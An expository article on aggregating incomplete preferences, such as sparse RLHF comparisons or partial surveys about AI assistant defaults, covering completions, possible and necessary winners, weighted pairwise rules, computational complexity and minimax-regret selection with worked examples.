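# Collective decisions for AI when most stakeholders' preferences are incomplete

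## Partial ballots and their completions

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. In its standard model, which comes from elections, every voter ranks every option from best to worst, and a voting rule uses those rankings to pick a winner. The model covers any group that must make one choice for everybody, and researchers now apply it to AI systems. For example, a company that sets the default behaviour of an AI assistant chooses one policy for all its users, who disagree about what it should be. Few users will have ranked all the policies on offer. Some will have compared two or three, and most will have said nothing.

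AI developers already train their models on data of this sort. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's outputs, and the developer steers the model towards the outputs they prefer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats this as a problem of social choice. It notes that the comparisons cover only a sparse set of outputs and come from a small subset of evaluators, although the result has to serve a much broader population. Some of the analyses it reviews allow each person only one comparison. Requiring full rankings from everyone is rarely practical. Lu and Boutilier (2020) observe that in everyday uses of social choice, such as web search and product recommendation, the number of options is often extremely large, and the effort of ranking them all may be out of proportion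 to the stakes. The group can instead check whether the answers it has are enough to determine the outcome and, if they aren't, work out which option is safest and what to ask next.

### Options, ballots and voting rules

Let m be the number of options and n the number of voters. A complete ballot ranks all m options without ties, and a profile is the collection of all n ballots. A voting rule assigns one or more winners to every complete profile. If several options tie, a tie-break such as a fixed order of priority can pick one.

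Many familiar voting rules are scoring rules. With m options, a scoring rule fixes m numbers, the largest first, and an option gets the j-th number from every voter who ranks it in j-th place. The option with the most points wins. Xia and Conitzer, in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, give the usual examples. Plurality gives one point for first place only. Under k-approval, each of a voter's top k options gets one point. Veto gives one point for every place except the last, so the option with the fewest last places wins. Borda gives m−1 points for first place, m−2 for second, and so on down to 0. Equivalently, an option earns one Borda point for every option the voter ranks below it, and this description is more useful when ballots are incomplete.

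Other rules compare options two at a time by majority vote. Copeland gives an option one point for every rival it beats and usually half a point for a tie. Maximin scores each option by how many voters side with it in its worst contest, and elects the option with the highest score. An option that beats every other in a majority vote is the Condorcet winner, and both Copeland and maximin elect it. There may be no such option, because one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

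Instant-runoff voting (IRV) removes the option with the fewest first places, passes its votes to the next choice on each ballot, and repeats this until one option is left. Xia and Conitzer list it as single transferable vote. Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2010), in *Incompleteness and incomparability in preference aggregation*, illustrate it with five voters. A and B have two first places each and C has one. C is removed and its vote goes to A, that voter's second choice, so A beats B by three votes to two.

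### What a partial ballot leaves open

A partial ballot records what the organisers know of one voter's ranking. Mathematically, it is a strict partial order, a set of statements of the form "x is above y" in which no option is above itself, and x is above z whenever x is above y and y is above z. Some pairs may stay unordered. A completion of a partial ballot is a full ranking that agrees with every statement in it, and a completion of a profile contains one completion of each voter's ballot. Each ballot can be completed independently of the others, so the number of completions of a profile is the product of the numbers for each ballot. Lang's *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* gives an example with three voters and three options. One voter names only a favourite, which leaves two completions. Another says only that b is better than a, which leaves three. The last voter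 ranks everything, so the profile has 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 completions.

Real data tend to be incomplete in a few typical ways, which Lang's survey describes. Often some voters have submitted complete ballots and the rest have submitted nothing. The remaining voters may not have voted yet, as in a poll to find a meeting date, or they may be a coalition waiting to see the other ballots before choosing its own. The mathematics is the same in both cases.

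Another common type is the top-k ballot, on which the voter ranks only a few favourites. Every unranked option counts as lower than every ranked one. Organisers can let each voter choose how many options to rank, or ask for the best few and the worst few.

A ranking of only the options a voter knows resembles a top-k ballot but carries less information. If someone ranks the films they have seen, an unseen film might belong anywhere in the ranking, including at the top. When options arrive late, every voter's ranking is incomplete in this way. In Lang's example, a committee has already interviewed and ranked one batch of job applicants when more apply. Less is unknown in the case of cloning, where the new options are near-copies of an existing one, because each voter will place the copies next to the original and only the order among them is open.

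The number of completions of a single ballot shows how different these shapes are. With ten options in all:

| What the voter has given | Where the other options can go | Completions of the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Anywhere | 3,628,800 |
| One comparison of two options | Anywhere | 1,814,400 |
| A ranking of three familiar options | Anywhere | 604,800 |
| A ranking of the top three | Below those three | 5,040 |
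| A ranking of eight options, before two more arrive | Anywhere | 90 |
| A ranking of eight options, one of which then gains two near-copies | Next to the original | 6 |

Anyone who collects opinions on AI policies needs to know which of these kinds of partial ballot they have. An analyst who mistakes a ranking of three familiar policies for a top-three ballot puts every unfamiliar policy at the bottom, and a new proposal would then lose because few people had heard of it. Reading the list correctly can still leave the winner unclear. Lang warns that lists of familiar options usually provide so little information that almost every option could still win.

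Partial orders do not capture every kind of partial knowledge. Lang also describes models in which the organisers have a probability distribution over each voter's possible rankings, or know that the voter's ranking differs from a default ranking by at most a fixed number of swaps. Still, partial orders are the natural starting point because they can directly represent a comparison of two options.

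### Five voters and three default policies

Suppose that five voters must choose among three default policies for an AI assistant, A, B and C.

| Voter | Known preferences | Completions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 1 |
| 2 | A, B, C | 1 |
| 3 | B, A, C | 1 |
| 4 | None | 6 |
| 5 | B above C | 3 |

Voter 5's ranking could be ABC, BAC or BCA. The profile therefore has 6 × 3 = 18 completions.

Finding how many Borda points each policy can get doesn't require listing all 18. Konczak and Lang, who introduced possible and necessary winners in *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*, show there that an option's best and worst places on a ballot depend only on how many options the voter is known to rank above and below it. Its best place is one more than the number known to be above it, and its worst place is m minus the number known to be below it. The option is therefore sure of one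 Borda point for each option known to be below it, and can get at most m−1 minus the number known to be above it.

Voters 1 to 3 give A five points, B four and C none. Voter 4 could give any of the three policies anything from 0 to 2. Voter 5 could give A anything from 0 to 2, B either 1 or 2, and C either 0 or 1. The totals follow by addition:

| Policy | Voters 1 to 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Borda score |
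|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 5 to 9 |
| B | 4 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 5 to 8 |
| C | 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 |

Each range describes one policy on its own, and the extremes need not occur together. Every completion distributes exactly 15 points, so one policy can gain points only if another loses them. For example, A reaches 9 only if voters 4 and 5 both put it first. Voter 5's ranking must then be A, B, C, which gives B one point, and voter 4 can give B at most one more. B therefore finishes on 5 or 6, well below the 8 at the top of its range.

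### Preferences that do not exist

All of this assumes that voter 5 has a view of A but has not stated it. That may be false, because different reasons can leave the same blank on a ballot. Konczak and Lang separate "epistemic" incompleteness, where the voter has a full ranking that the organisers only partly know, from "intrinsic" incompleteness, where the voter declines to compare some options. Pini and colleagues give examples of intrinsic gaps. A reader may not want to rank a biography against a novel because the standards for judging them are too different, and a shopper may be unable to compare a fast, expensive laptop with a slow, cheap one. In the talk *Collective Decision Making with Incomplete Individual Opinions*, Terzopoulou lists several reasons for gaps in opinions: people may be unable to compare some options, may not want to think about them, or may lack the resources to judge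 them.

Completions make sense only for epistemic incompleteness. There, the true profile is one of the 18, so anything that holds in all 18 holds in the true profile. If voter 5 finds A incomparable with B and C, the true profile is not among the 18, because every completion ranks A against B and C for voter 5, who has no such ranking. The range from 5 to 9 for A would then partly reflect uncertainty about a ranking that does not exist, and a follow-up question to voter 5 could narrow it only by prompting an answer made up on the spot.

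Pini and colleagues use a model that represents both kinds of gap. For each pair of options, a voter can prefer either one, call them equal or call them incomparable. Pairs on which the organisers have no information are marked "unknown". A completion replaces each unknown with any of the other four relations, as long as the result is transitive. This is useful in practice because a voter can report incomparability as an answer instead of leaving a blank. But completions may then contain incomparable pairs, which the rules defined above do not accept, so the group needs a rule that does.

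Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, construct rules that do. They take a ballot to be any set of pairwise comparisons without a cycle, and they do not even require transitivity. Their example is a person who prefers the New York Times app to Facebook for news, and Facebook to Gmail for talking to friends, but who cannot rank the New York Times against Gmail because the two serve unrelated purposes. Each comparison on a ballot gets a weight w that depends only on how many comparisons the ballot contains. When the aim is to elect one winner, the score of an option x is

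score(x) = sum over all voters of w(size of the ballot) × (number of options that the voter explicitly ranks below x)

and the highest score wins. If everyone submits a full ranking, all ballots have the same size, the weights make no difference, and the winner is the Borda winner. The weights matter only when some ballots are shorter than others.

Two choices of w stand out. Constant weights count every comparison equally. "Equal-and-even" weights divide a total of one equally among the comparisons on a ballot, so each counts for 1 on a ballot of one and for 1/3 on a ballot of three. Among the five voters, constant weights give A and B five points each, so they tie. Equal-and-even weights give A 5/3 and B 7/3, so B wins. The difference comes entirely from voter 5, whose single comparison of B with C now counts as much as voter 1's whole ballot. Voter 4 compared nothing and so has no influence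 under either choice.

Terzopoulou and Endriss look for principles for choosing between the weights. One principle, a very cautious form of majority rule, applies to two options, a and b, that no voter compares with anything else. If more voters prefer b to a than a to b, then a must not win. They prove that only constant weights always satisfy this condition.

The proof rests on one inequality. Suppose there are n voters, where n is odd. On ballots of one size, (n−1)/2 of them rank a above b, and on ballots of another size, the other (n+1)/2 rank b above a. All their remaining comparisons are about other options. The majority favours b, so the condition holds only if (n−1)/2 times the weight on a's side is less than (n+1)/2 times the weight on b's side. The ratio of a's weight to b's must then be below 1 + 2/(n−1). This bound shrinks to 1 as n grows, and the condition has to hold for groups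 of every size, so the weight on a's side cannot be larger. Repeating the argument with the ballot sizes swapped shows that the weight on b's side cannot be larger either, so the weights must be equal.

The result is striking because the condition is so weak that it is hard to object to. But the result applies only to weight rules, and a different principle leads to different weights. Suppose several voters have ballots of equal size that neither overlap nor contradict one another, and they agree before the vote that each will submit all of the group's comparisons. Terzopoulou and Endriss show that equal-and-even weights are the only ones under which such a pact never changes the outcome, and no weight rule satisfies both principles.

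This is a dilemma for a group in which most people have answered little. A full ranking of ten options contains 45 comparisons. Under constant weights, someone who supplies it has 45 times the total weight of someone who compared one pair, so a few diligent voters could decide for everyone. Equal-and-even weights remove that advantage but sometimes overrule a plain majority on a pair. Terzopoulou mentions that fewer comparisons may mean more focus, while more comparisons may mean more experience. In *Voting with Incomplete Preferences*, Endriss (2019) also worries that weights that increase with the size of the ballot might tempt voters to invent comparisons.

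### How hard the computations are

A person can check 18 completions by hand. But if five voters each rank their top three out of ten options, there are about 3 × 10¹⁸ completions, too many for any computer to check one by one. Larger cases therefore require a method that doesn't list every completion, and computer scientists have standard terms for describing whether such a method exists.

Growth notation describes how the work increases with the size of the problem, ignoring constant factors. Konczak and Lang's method for finding the score ranges takes O(n·m²) steps, because for each of n voters it compares each of m options with the others. Doubling the number of voters roughly doubles the work, and doubling the number of options roughly quadruples it. O gives an upper limit on growth, Ω gives a lower limit, and Θ means the two limits match.

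A problem belongs to the class P if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. Computer scientists treat such problems as manageable, even though the power can be very large. Pini and colleagues point out that if a rule ignores who cast which ballot, only the number of voters behind each possible ranking matters, so with n voters and m options there are at most (n+1)^(m!) cases to check. The exponent is 6 for three options and 120 for five, which is still a fixed power of n but too large to be practical.

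The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" comes with evidence that is quick to check. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check once filled in. Whether option A wins in at least one completion is an NP question, because a completion in which A wins can be checked by running the voting rule once. The class coNP contains the questions for which a "no" comes with evidence that is quick to check. Whether A wins in every completion is a coNP question, because a single completion in which A loses shows that the answer is no.

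An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. A coNP-complete problem is one of the hardest in coNP in the same sense. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of searching Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with one another. Tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, including this one and finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, and either all of them have fast methods or none does.

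Nobody has yet proved whether P and NP differ. Most computer scientists believe they do, in which case no NP-complete problem has a polynomial method. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 96% in late November. Older texts often define "NP-complete" as "takes exponential time", but that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that, as Aaronson notes, OpenAI and Anthropic have recently refuted. The term also describes the worst case, and Pini and colleagues stress that a problem that is hard in the worst case may still be easy on the instances that come up in practice.

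The two readings of a blank pair lead to different computations. Xia and Conitzer show that if voters have complete rankings but reveal only part of them, deciding whether an option can still win under Borda is NP-complete, even when each ballot leaves at most four pairs open. If voters instead hold no view on the blank pairs, Terzopoulou and Endriss's rules give the winner in polynomial time, because they only add up the comparisons that voters made.

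## Testing whether the winner is already settled

Suppose voters have full rankings, but the organisers know only part of them. Konczak and Lang call an option a possible winner if it wins in at least one completion of the known rankings, and a necessary winner if it wins in every completion. There is always a possible winner, because the voting rule elects something in each completion, but there may be no necessary winner. As voters reveal more, some completions are ruled out, so the set of possible winners can only shrink and the set of necessary winners can only grow. Once every ballot is complete, the two sets are the same.

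Because options can tie, Xia and Conitzer distinguish an option that wins alone in every completion from a necessary co-winner, which has the top score in every completion but may share it.

When the five voters choose a default policy under Borda, C cannot win because it gets at most 3 points and A gets at least 5. A wins if voters 4 and 5 both put it first. If they both put B first, B wins with 8 points against at most 7 for A. So A and B are both possible winners, but neither is a necessary winner. A wins alone in nine of the 18 completions, B wins alone in six, and they tie in three.

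Suppose voter 4 now submits the ranking A, B, C. Only voter 5's ballot is still incomplete, and its three possible completions give A and B scores of 9 and 6, 8 and 7, or 7 and 7. A wins or ties in every case, so it is now a necessary co-winner. If the tie-break favours A, the organisers can declare A the winner without asking voter 5 for more information.

### The test for a necessary winner

One shortcut is to compare score ranges. If A's lowest possible score is at least as high as every rival's highest possible score, A is a necessary winner. But A can also be a necessary winner when a rival's highest possible score exceeds A's lowest, contrary to what Konczak and Lang believed.

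Suppose one of five voters ranks the policies A, B, C, two rank them B, A, C, and the last two say only that A is above B. A's lowest possible Borda score is 6 and B's highest is 7, so judging by the score ranges alone, B might win. But those two scores can't occur together, because on each of the last two ballots A drops to one point only if C is first, and B rises to one point only if C is last. A is therefore at least one point ahead of B on each of those ballots, and at least one point ahead over all five. C gets at most 4 points, so A is a necessary winner, although comparing the ranges doesn't show this.

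Xia and Conitzer's test avoids the mistake by working with the gap between two options instead of their separate scores. To test option x, take each rival y in turn and do the following:

1. On every ballot where the voter has not placed x above y, put y in its best possible place and x in its worst. Both fit into the same ranking.
2. On every ballot where the voter has placed x above y, keep between them only the options that the voter's answers force to be there. Then slide this block of options up or down the ranking, as far as the other answers allow, to where x's lead over y is smallest.
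3. Add up the gaps. If y comes out ahead, x is not a necessary winner. If no rival comes out ahead, x is a necessary co-winner, and if no rival even ties, x wins alone in every completion.

Sliding the block makes no difference under Borda, because each position is worth one point less than the one above it. It matters under plurality, where x outscores y only if x is ranked first, so the block should move down whenever another alternative can be ranked first.

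For the original five voters, the test gives these gaps:

| Voter | A's lead over B, at its smallest | B's lead over A, at its smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | −2 | −2 |
| 5 | −2 (ranking B, C, A) | −1 (ranking A, B, C) |
| Total | −3 | −4 |

Either policy can lose to the other, so neither is a necessary winner.

The test is fast because each voter's blanks can be filled in independently of everyone else's. The gap between x's total and a rival y's is the sum of the gaps on individual ballots, so the worst completion of the profile for x against y combines the worst completion of each ballot. Different rivals may require different completions, but x can still be checked against each rival separately, since losing to any one of them in any completion rules x out as a settled winner.

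With 100 options and 10,000 voters, testing every option against every rival means computing 99 million gaps. *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* (Chakraborty, Delemazure and colleagues, 2020) shows how to avoid most of that work. Only an option with the highest best-case score can be a necessary winner, because any other option loses in the completion where that score occurs. For the five voters, only A needs testing. The paper's program took 10 seconds or less on profiles with 100 options and 10,000 voters under plurality, 2-approval and Borda.

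### Why possible winners are harder to find

A candidate x is a possible winner only if there is a single completion in which no rival beats x. Consider a plurality vote among seven people. A, B and C have two first places each, and the seventh voter puts C last but has not compared A and B. C ties with A if the seventh vote goes to B, and ties with B if it goes to A. But in either case the rival who gets that vote finishes with three first places, so C loses in both completions and is not a possible winner.

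Konczak and Lang were wrong to claim that score ranges also identify the possible winners, and their worked example contains a counterexample. One voter puts W first and Z last but does not rank X against Y. Two others rank Y, X, W and say nothing about Z. Under Borda, X can reach 6 points, while Y is guaranteed only 5 and W only 3, so X passes the range test. But Y is above X on two ballots and at most one point behind on the third, so Y always beats X. Xia and Conitzer's hardness result for Borda means that no other quick test can repair the claim unless P equals NP.

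Xia and Conitzer's proof starts from a puzzle known to be NP-complete. There are 3k people and a list of permitted trios, and the task is to pick k trios so that everyone is in exactly one. The proof turns any such puzzle into a Borda election with one option for each person, the option c being tested, a rival w and a spare option d. In the version that lets c share the win, a set of complete ballots makes w start 4k points ahead of c, and c start one point ahead of each person's option.

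Each trio on the list contributes one partial ballot. The ballot starts with w just above the trio and d just below it, but the voter has not compared w with any of these four options, so w can move down past them. Moving w past all four takes four points from w and gives one to each option it passes. For c to win, w must lose 4k points in total. Each person's option can gain only one point without overtaking c, so w can lose at most 3k points by passing people's options. It must lose at least k more by passing d, which it can do only after passing the whole trio above d. So w must drop below d on k ballots whose trios don't overlap, and those trios solve the puzzle. A fast test for possible winners would therefore give a fast way to solve the puzzle.

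Plurality avoids this difficulty. To test x, we give it every ballot that could rank it first and call the total t. Then x can at least tie for first if each remaining ballot can go to a rival that could top it, with no rival getting more than t. Checking this is a standard network flow problem, for which fast methods have existed for decades.

### Results for each voting rule

Xia and Conitzer's table also covers some other rules. Bucklin finds the smallest k for which some option is in the top k of more than half the ballots, and elects that option. Ranked pairs goes through the majority preferences from largest to smallest, fixes each one unless it contradicts those already fixed, and elects the option at the top of the resulting ranking. A knockout holds a series of majority votes between two options, eliminating the loser each time. Plurality with runoff holds a majority vote between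 the two options with the most first places.

| Rule | Is x a possible winner? | Is x a necessary winner? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | Fast | Fast |
| Borda, k-approval for k of 2 or more | NP-complete | Fast |
| Maximin, Bucklin | NP-complete | Fast |
| Copeland, ranked pairs, knockout | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| IRV | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Plurality with runoff, if a tie counts as winning | Fast | coNP-complete |
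| Plurality with runoff, if x must win alone | NP-complete | Fast |

Under plurality with runoff, a fast test for possible co-winners can also detect a necessary sole winner. An option wins alone in every completion of the preferences exactly when no rival can win or share a win in any completion, so running the test on each rival is enough.

Maximin and Copeland both use majority contests, but only maximin has a fast test for necessary winners. Under maximin, an option's score is its support in its worst contest. To check whether option x is a necessary winner, the test tries each rival y that might beat x, paired with each opponent that might give x its worst contest. For each pair, every ballot has a completion that is best for y, regardless of the other ballots. Under Copeland, an option gets a whole point when its support in a contest crosses one half, so the effect of changing one ballot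 depends on all the others.

Later work by Betzler and Dorn and by Baumeister and Rothe completed the classification of "pure" scoring rules by how hard these tests are. A scoring rule is pure if its list of scores for m+1 options comes from inserting one number into its list for m options. The necessary-winner test is fast for all of these rules. The possible-winner test is fast for plurality and veto and NP-complete for all the rest.

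Testing whether a candidate can still win can be hard even when little information is missing. Dey and Misra (2016), in *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information that makes Finding Possible Winners Hard*, identify how much missing information makes the problem NP-complete. For Borda, maximin and Bucklin, the test is fast if each ballot leaves at most one pair of candidates unordered, and NP-complete if it may leave two. For k-approval, with k of at least 2, it is fast with up to three unordered pairs per ballot and NP-complete with up to four. For Copeland with half a point for a tie, it is NP-complete even with at most one unordered pair per ballot, which leaves at most two ways to complete each ballot.

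### What makes the hard cases manageable

These results assume that the number of options can grow without limit. If the number is fixed and every vote counts the same, both tests take polynomial time under any rule that is fast to run, so a company choosing among three default policies can easily run either test.

The difficulty of the possible-winner test also depends on the form of the ballots. Some ballots, such as top-k ballots, sort the options into tiers, with a known order between tiers and nothing known within them. On tiered ballots, the test becomes fast for 2-approval and every other rule with only two different scores. It stays NP-complete for Borda, even if each voter has ranked the best few and the worst few options and left only a middle group open.

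Checking whether an option could still win generally remains computationally hard when each ballot ranks only the options the voter knows. *The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains* (Chakraborty and Kolaitis, 2020) proves that this problem is NP-complete for every pure scoring rule except plurality and veto, even when each ballot omits at most two options.

Xia and Conitzer report that when every voter has ranked the same initial options and new ones are then added, Borda and Bucklin have fast tests, while the problem remains hard for maximin and Copeland. A new option can also help an existing one. In an example from Lang, twelve people vote by plurality, giving five first places to a, four to b and three to c, with ties going to the earlier letter. If one new option takes two of a's votes, b wins. A single new option cannot make c win, because it would have to take at least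 five votes from a and b to put both behind c, and it would then win itself. If two new options share those votes, c can win, provided it has priority in a tie with a new option.

Chakraborty and colleagues measured how long it takes in practice to find the possible winners. Their program works in three stages. The first uses score limits to accept the option with the highest best-case score as a possible winner and rule out any option whose best-case score is below the average score. For each option still undecided, the second stage tries to build a completion in which that option wins, placing its strongest rivals as low as possible. If this fails, the third stage uses integer programming, a general method for finding whole numbers that satisfy a list of constraints. It creates a yes-or-no variable for each combination of voter, option and place, or 6.25 million variables for 25 options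 and 10,000 voters.

In one set of tests, with 25 options and between 10 and 10,000 voters, the program ran on 75 artificial profiles under each rule. Under 2-approval, 13 profiles needed the last stage, and all of them finished in under 148 seconds. Under Borda, only nine needed it, but six of those hit the 2,000-second time limit. The other 66 took less than 53 seconds each. So most cases are quick, but an organiser can't count on a quick result every time.

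### When most voters are silent

Fast computation doesn't help if the ballots contain too little information to settle the outcome. Under plurality, the leader is a necessary co-winner if its lead over each rival is at least the number of people who haven't voted. A similar limit applies to every scoring rule.

Suppose that b of the n ballots are blank and that b is more than half of n. Let the scoring rule give s₁ points for first place and sₘ for last, with s₁ greater than sₘ. Choose any option x and any rival y. Complete all the blank ballots with y first and x last, which gives y a gain of b(s₁ − sₘ) over x. On the other n − b ballots, x can gain at most (n − b)(s₁ − sₘ) over y. So y finishes ahead by at least

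(2b − n)(s₁ − sₘ),

which is positive because b is more than half of n. Hence x loses in this completion. The argument works for every x, so no option is a necessary winner, however strongly the people who answered agree.

The majority-based rules IRV, Copeland and maximin also leave every option a possible winner when more than half the voters are silent. The silent voters could all rank the same option first, and these rules elect any option that more than half the voters rank first.

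Under Borda, it takes even fewer blank ballots to rule out a necessary winner. A ballot gives its first choice m−1 points and the other options an average of (m−2)/2, a difference of m/2. Across the n − b answered ballots, an option can therefore lead the average rival by at most (n − b)m/2, and at least one rival does as well as that average. The b blank ballots can reduce the option's lead over that rival by b(m−1), so no option is a necessary winner once the share of blank ballots exceeds m/(3m−2). This threshold is about 43% for three options and 36% for ten, and it falls towards a third as the number of options grows. If 600 out of 1,000 users rank ten policies and all 600 put the same one first, the other 400 could still defeat it.

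In another electorate, all 1,000 users have named only their favourite policy. Every ballot is partial, yet the plurality result is final. If more than 500 users named the same policy, it also wins under IRV, Copeland and maximin, however the ballots are completed. Borda is again the exception, because a majority of first places doesn't guarantee a win. With ten policies, a voter who names policy x first guarantees it a lead of only one point over a rival y, because y may be second. A voter who names something else may put x last and y first or second, leaving x eight or nine points behind y on that ballot. So x needs about nine-tenths of the first places to be certain of winning.

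Most stakeholders' preferences are incomplete in both electorates, but the missing parts can change the result in only one of them. Whether they can depends on the rule as well as the data.

### Knowing when to stop asking

Organisers who collect preferences gradually need to know when they can stop. They can stop once one option wins under every possible completion of the preferences collected so far, because further answers can't change the outcome. Checking whether such an option exists is the necessary-winner problem.

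In *Vote Elicitation*, Conitzer and Sandholm study the case where organisers ask each person for a whole ballot, so at any point some ballots are complete and the rest are blank. They show that checking whether the winner is already settled is computationally easy under plurality, Borda, Copeland, maximin and approval voting (where voters mark each option as acceptable or not), but hard under IRV, even if only one ballot is missing.

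The argument about instant-runoff voting uses an option h that is ranked first on almost half the ballots and so always reaches the last round. The other ballots are arranged so that h loses only if it faces one particular option in that round. Whether the missing ballot can get that option to the last round depends on the whole order of eliminations, and Bartholdi and Orlin had already proved that this kind of question is NP-complete.

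Organisers may instead ask anyone for single comparisons in any order, which leaves many ballots partly filled. Walsh (2008), in *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation*, proves that this choice can change how hard it is to tell whether they can stop. In a knockout where votes have different weights, as shareholders' votes do, organisers can always tell quickly if they collect whole ballots, but the problem is coNP-complete if they collect single comparisons and there are four or more options.

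In the proof, A plays B, the winner plays C, and the winner of that match plays D. Every open ballot already has A above C. Walsh chooses the other ballots so that D wins unless B beats A and C then beats B. For B to beat A, at least half the open weight must put B above A. For C to beat B, at least half must put C above B. No ballot can do both, because a ballot with B above A and A above C must also have B above C. So C can win only if the open ballots split into two groups of exactly equal weight, and deciding whether a list of numbers can be split that way is a well-known NP-complete problem. This difficulty disappears when voters submit whole ballots at once, because a voter who hasn't yet voted hasn't already ranked A above C.

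Walsh, relying on Conitzer and Sandholm's earlier work, lists Copeland as easy for single comparisons too, but Xia and Conitzer later proved that it is coNP-complete, even with a small fixed limit on the open pairs per ballot. Their proof should take precedence, since Conitzer and Sandholm's argument covers only ballots that are complete or blank. Copeland is therefore another rule for which asking for whole ballots makes it easier to tell when to stop, even when votes are unweighted.

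Some rules avoid this problem. Konczak and Lang show that an option is certain to be the Condorcet winner exactly when more than half of all voters have already placed it above each rival, taking the rivals one at a time. The organisers can check this by counting, whichever way they ask. Walsh adds that structure in people's preferences can help. Suppose that the policies lie on a line from strict to permissive, and that each person likes a policy less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. If the total weight of votes is odd, there is always a Condorcet winner, so the knockout becomes easy to test again. IRV remains hard to test when votes are weighted, even with only three options.

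Even when it is hard to determine exactly whether the winner is settled, organisers can in practice use a quick test, such as the one based on score ranges. The test can sometimes miss a settled outcome, which leads to a few unnecessary questions, but it must never declare an open outcome settled.

### When almost every option can still win

The more serious objection is that the answers may be correct but useless. Lang's warning about lists of familiar options extends to any profile with large gaps. Chakraborty and colleagues found several possible winners in both of their real datasets under every rule they tried. In one dataset, 5,456 people rated up to 24 kinds of travel attraction. In the other, 228 people compared eight desserts, each judging up to all 28 possible pairs. Their artificial profiles with the fewest known comparisons never needed integer programming, presumably because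 it is easy to construct a win for almost any option when ballots contain so little information.

The notion of a possible winner can be weak. In an extreme case, a policy can lose every comparison it is in and still be a possible winner under Borda scoring. Suppose 900 people each compare one pair out of ten policies, with 20 people for each of the 45 pairs, and policy x loses all 180 of its comparisons. If the ballots are completed with x as high as possible, it comes first on the 720 ballots that don't mention it and second on the other 180, for a Borda score of 7,920. Any rival comes first on only 20 ballots and gets at most 8 points on each of the others, so it scores at most 7,220 and x wins.

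The definitions treat this completion like any other, even though it requires 720 people who were never asked about x to make x their favourite. Lang describes two ways to get a more informative answer from such ballots. One is to count the completions in which each option wins. The other, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose score falls least short of the true winner's in the worst case.

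## Choosing an option by its worst-case regret

A group may have to decide before it has enough ballots to determine the winner. For example, a company may need a default policy by launch day, even though most users will never answer its survey. If there is no necessary winner yet, the list of possible winners doesn't help much, because it doesn't rank them. In *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*, Lu and Boutilier proposed choosing the option that would fall least short of the true winner if the missing preferences were as unfavourable to that option as possible. This criterion, minimax regret, was already used for decisions by a single person, and they were the first to apply it to voting.

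### The definitions

The method needs a voting rule that gives every option a score and elects the option with the highest. Write s(x, v) for the score of option x in a complete profile v, and C(p) for the set of completions of a partial profile p. Lu and Boutilier (2020), in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, define four quantities:

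- Regret(x, v) = max over y of [s(y, v) − s(x, v)]
- PMR(x, y, p) = max over v in C(p) of [s(y, v) − s(x, v)]
- MR(x, p) = max over v in C(p) of Regret(x, v) = max over y of PMR(x, y, p)
- MMR(p) = min over x of MR(x, p)

The regret of an option x is the number of points by which it falls short of the winner once all the ballots are complete. The pairwise max regret (PMR) is the most points by which a particular option y could beat x, and it is negative if x is certain to beat y. The max regret (MR) of x is its largest PMR over all options y. These include x itself, which gives a PMR of zero, so MR can't be negative. The group then chooses an option with the smallest max regret, MMR.

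The two expressions for MR agree because it doesn't matter whether one maximises first over rivals or first over completions. This lets the group deal with one rival at a time. Under a scoring rule it can also deal with one ballot at a time, as in the test for a necessary winner:

PMR(x, y, p) = sum over voters i of the largest value of s(y, vᵢ) − s(x, vᵢ)

where vᵢ ranges over the completions of voter i's ballot.

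For the five voters and three default policies, Borda gives these largest leads:

| Voter | B over A | C over A | A over B | C over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A, B, C) | −1 | −2 | +1 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 (A, B, C) | −1 | −2 | +1 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| 3 (B, A, C) | +1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 | +2 |
| 4 (nothing) | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 5 (B above C) | +2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
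| Total | 3 | −2 | 4 | −3 | 9 | 8 |

Policy A's maximum regret is 3, the larger of 3 and −2. B's is 4 and C's is 9, so the group chooses A. However voters 4 and 5 actually rank the policies, A is at most three points behind the true Borda winner. It is three points behind only if both of them rank the policies B, C, A, which gives B eight points and A five.

### The worst completion of one ballot

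Each table entry comes from completing one ballot in the way that most favours the rival y over x. Lu and Boutilier adapt these completions from Xia and Conitzer's test for a necessary winner.

If the voter placed x above y, the only options that stay between them are those the voter placed below x and above y. An option that is below x but not compared with y goes below y. One that is above y but not compared with x goes above x. Options compared with neither can go above both or below both. Under Borda, the ballot contributes −1, plus another −1 for each option between x and y.

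If the voter has placed y above x, the worst completion pushes them apart, with every option between them except those the voter has placed above y or below x. If the voter hasn't ordered the pair, y goes above x and the rest is the same. In both cases the Borda contribution is

m − 1 − (number of options known to be above y) − (number known to be below x).

With six options, x, y, p, q, r and s, the three cases might look like this:

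| What the voter has said | Worst completion for x | Lead of y over x |
|---|---|---|
| x above p, p above y, x above q, r above y | r, s, x, p, y, q | −2 |
| y above x, p above y | p, y, q, r, s, x | +4 |
| p above y, x above q | p, y, r, s, x, q | +3 |

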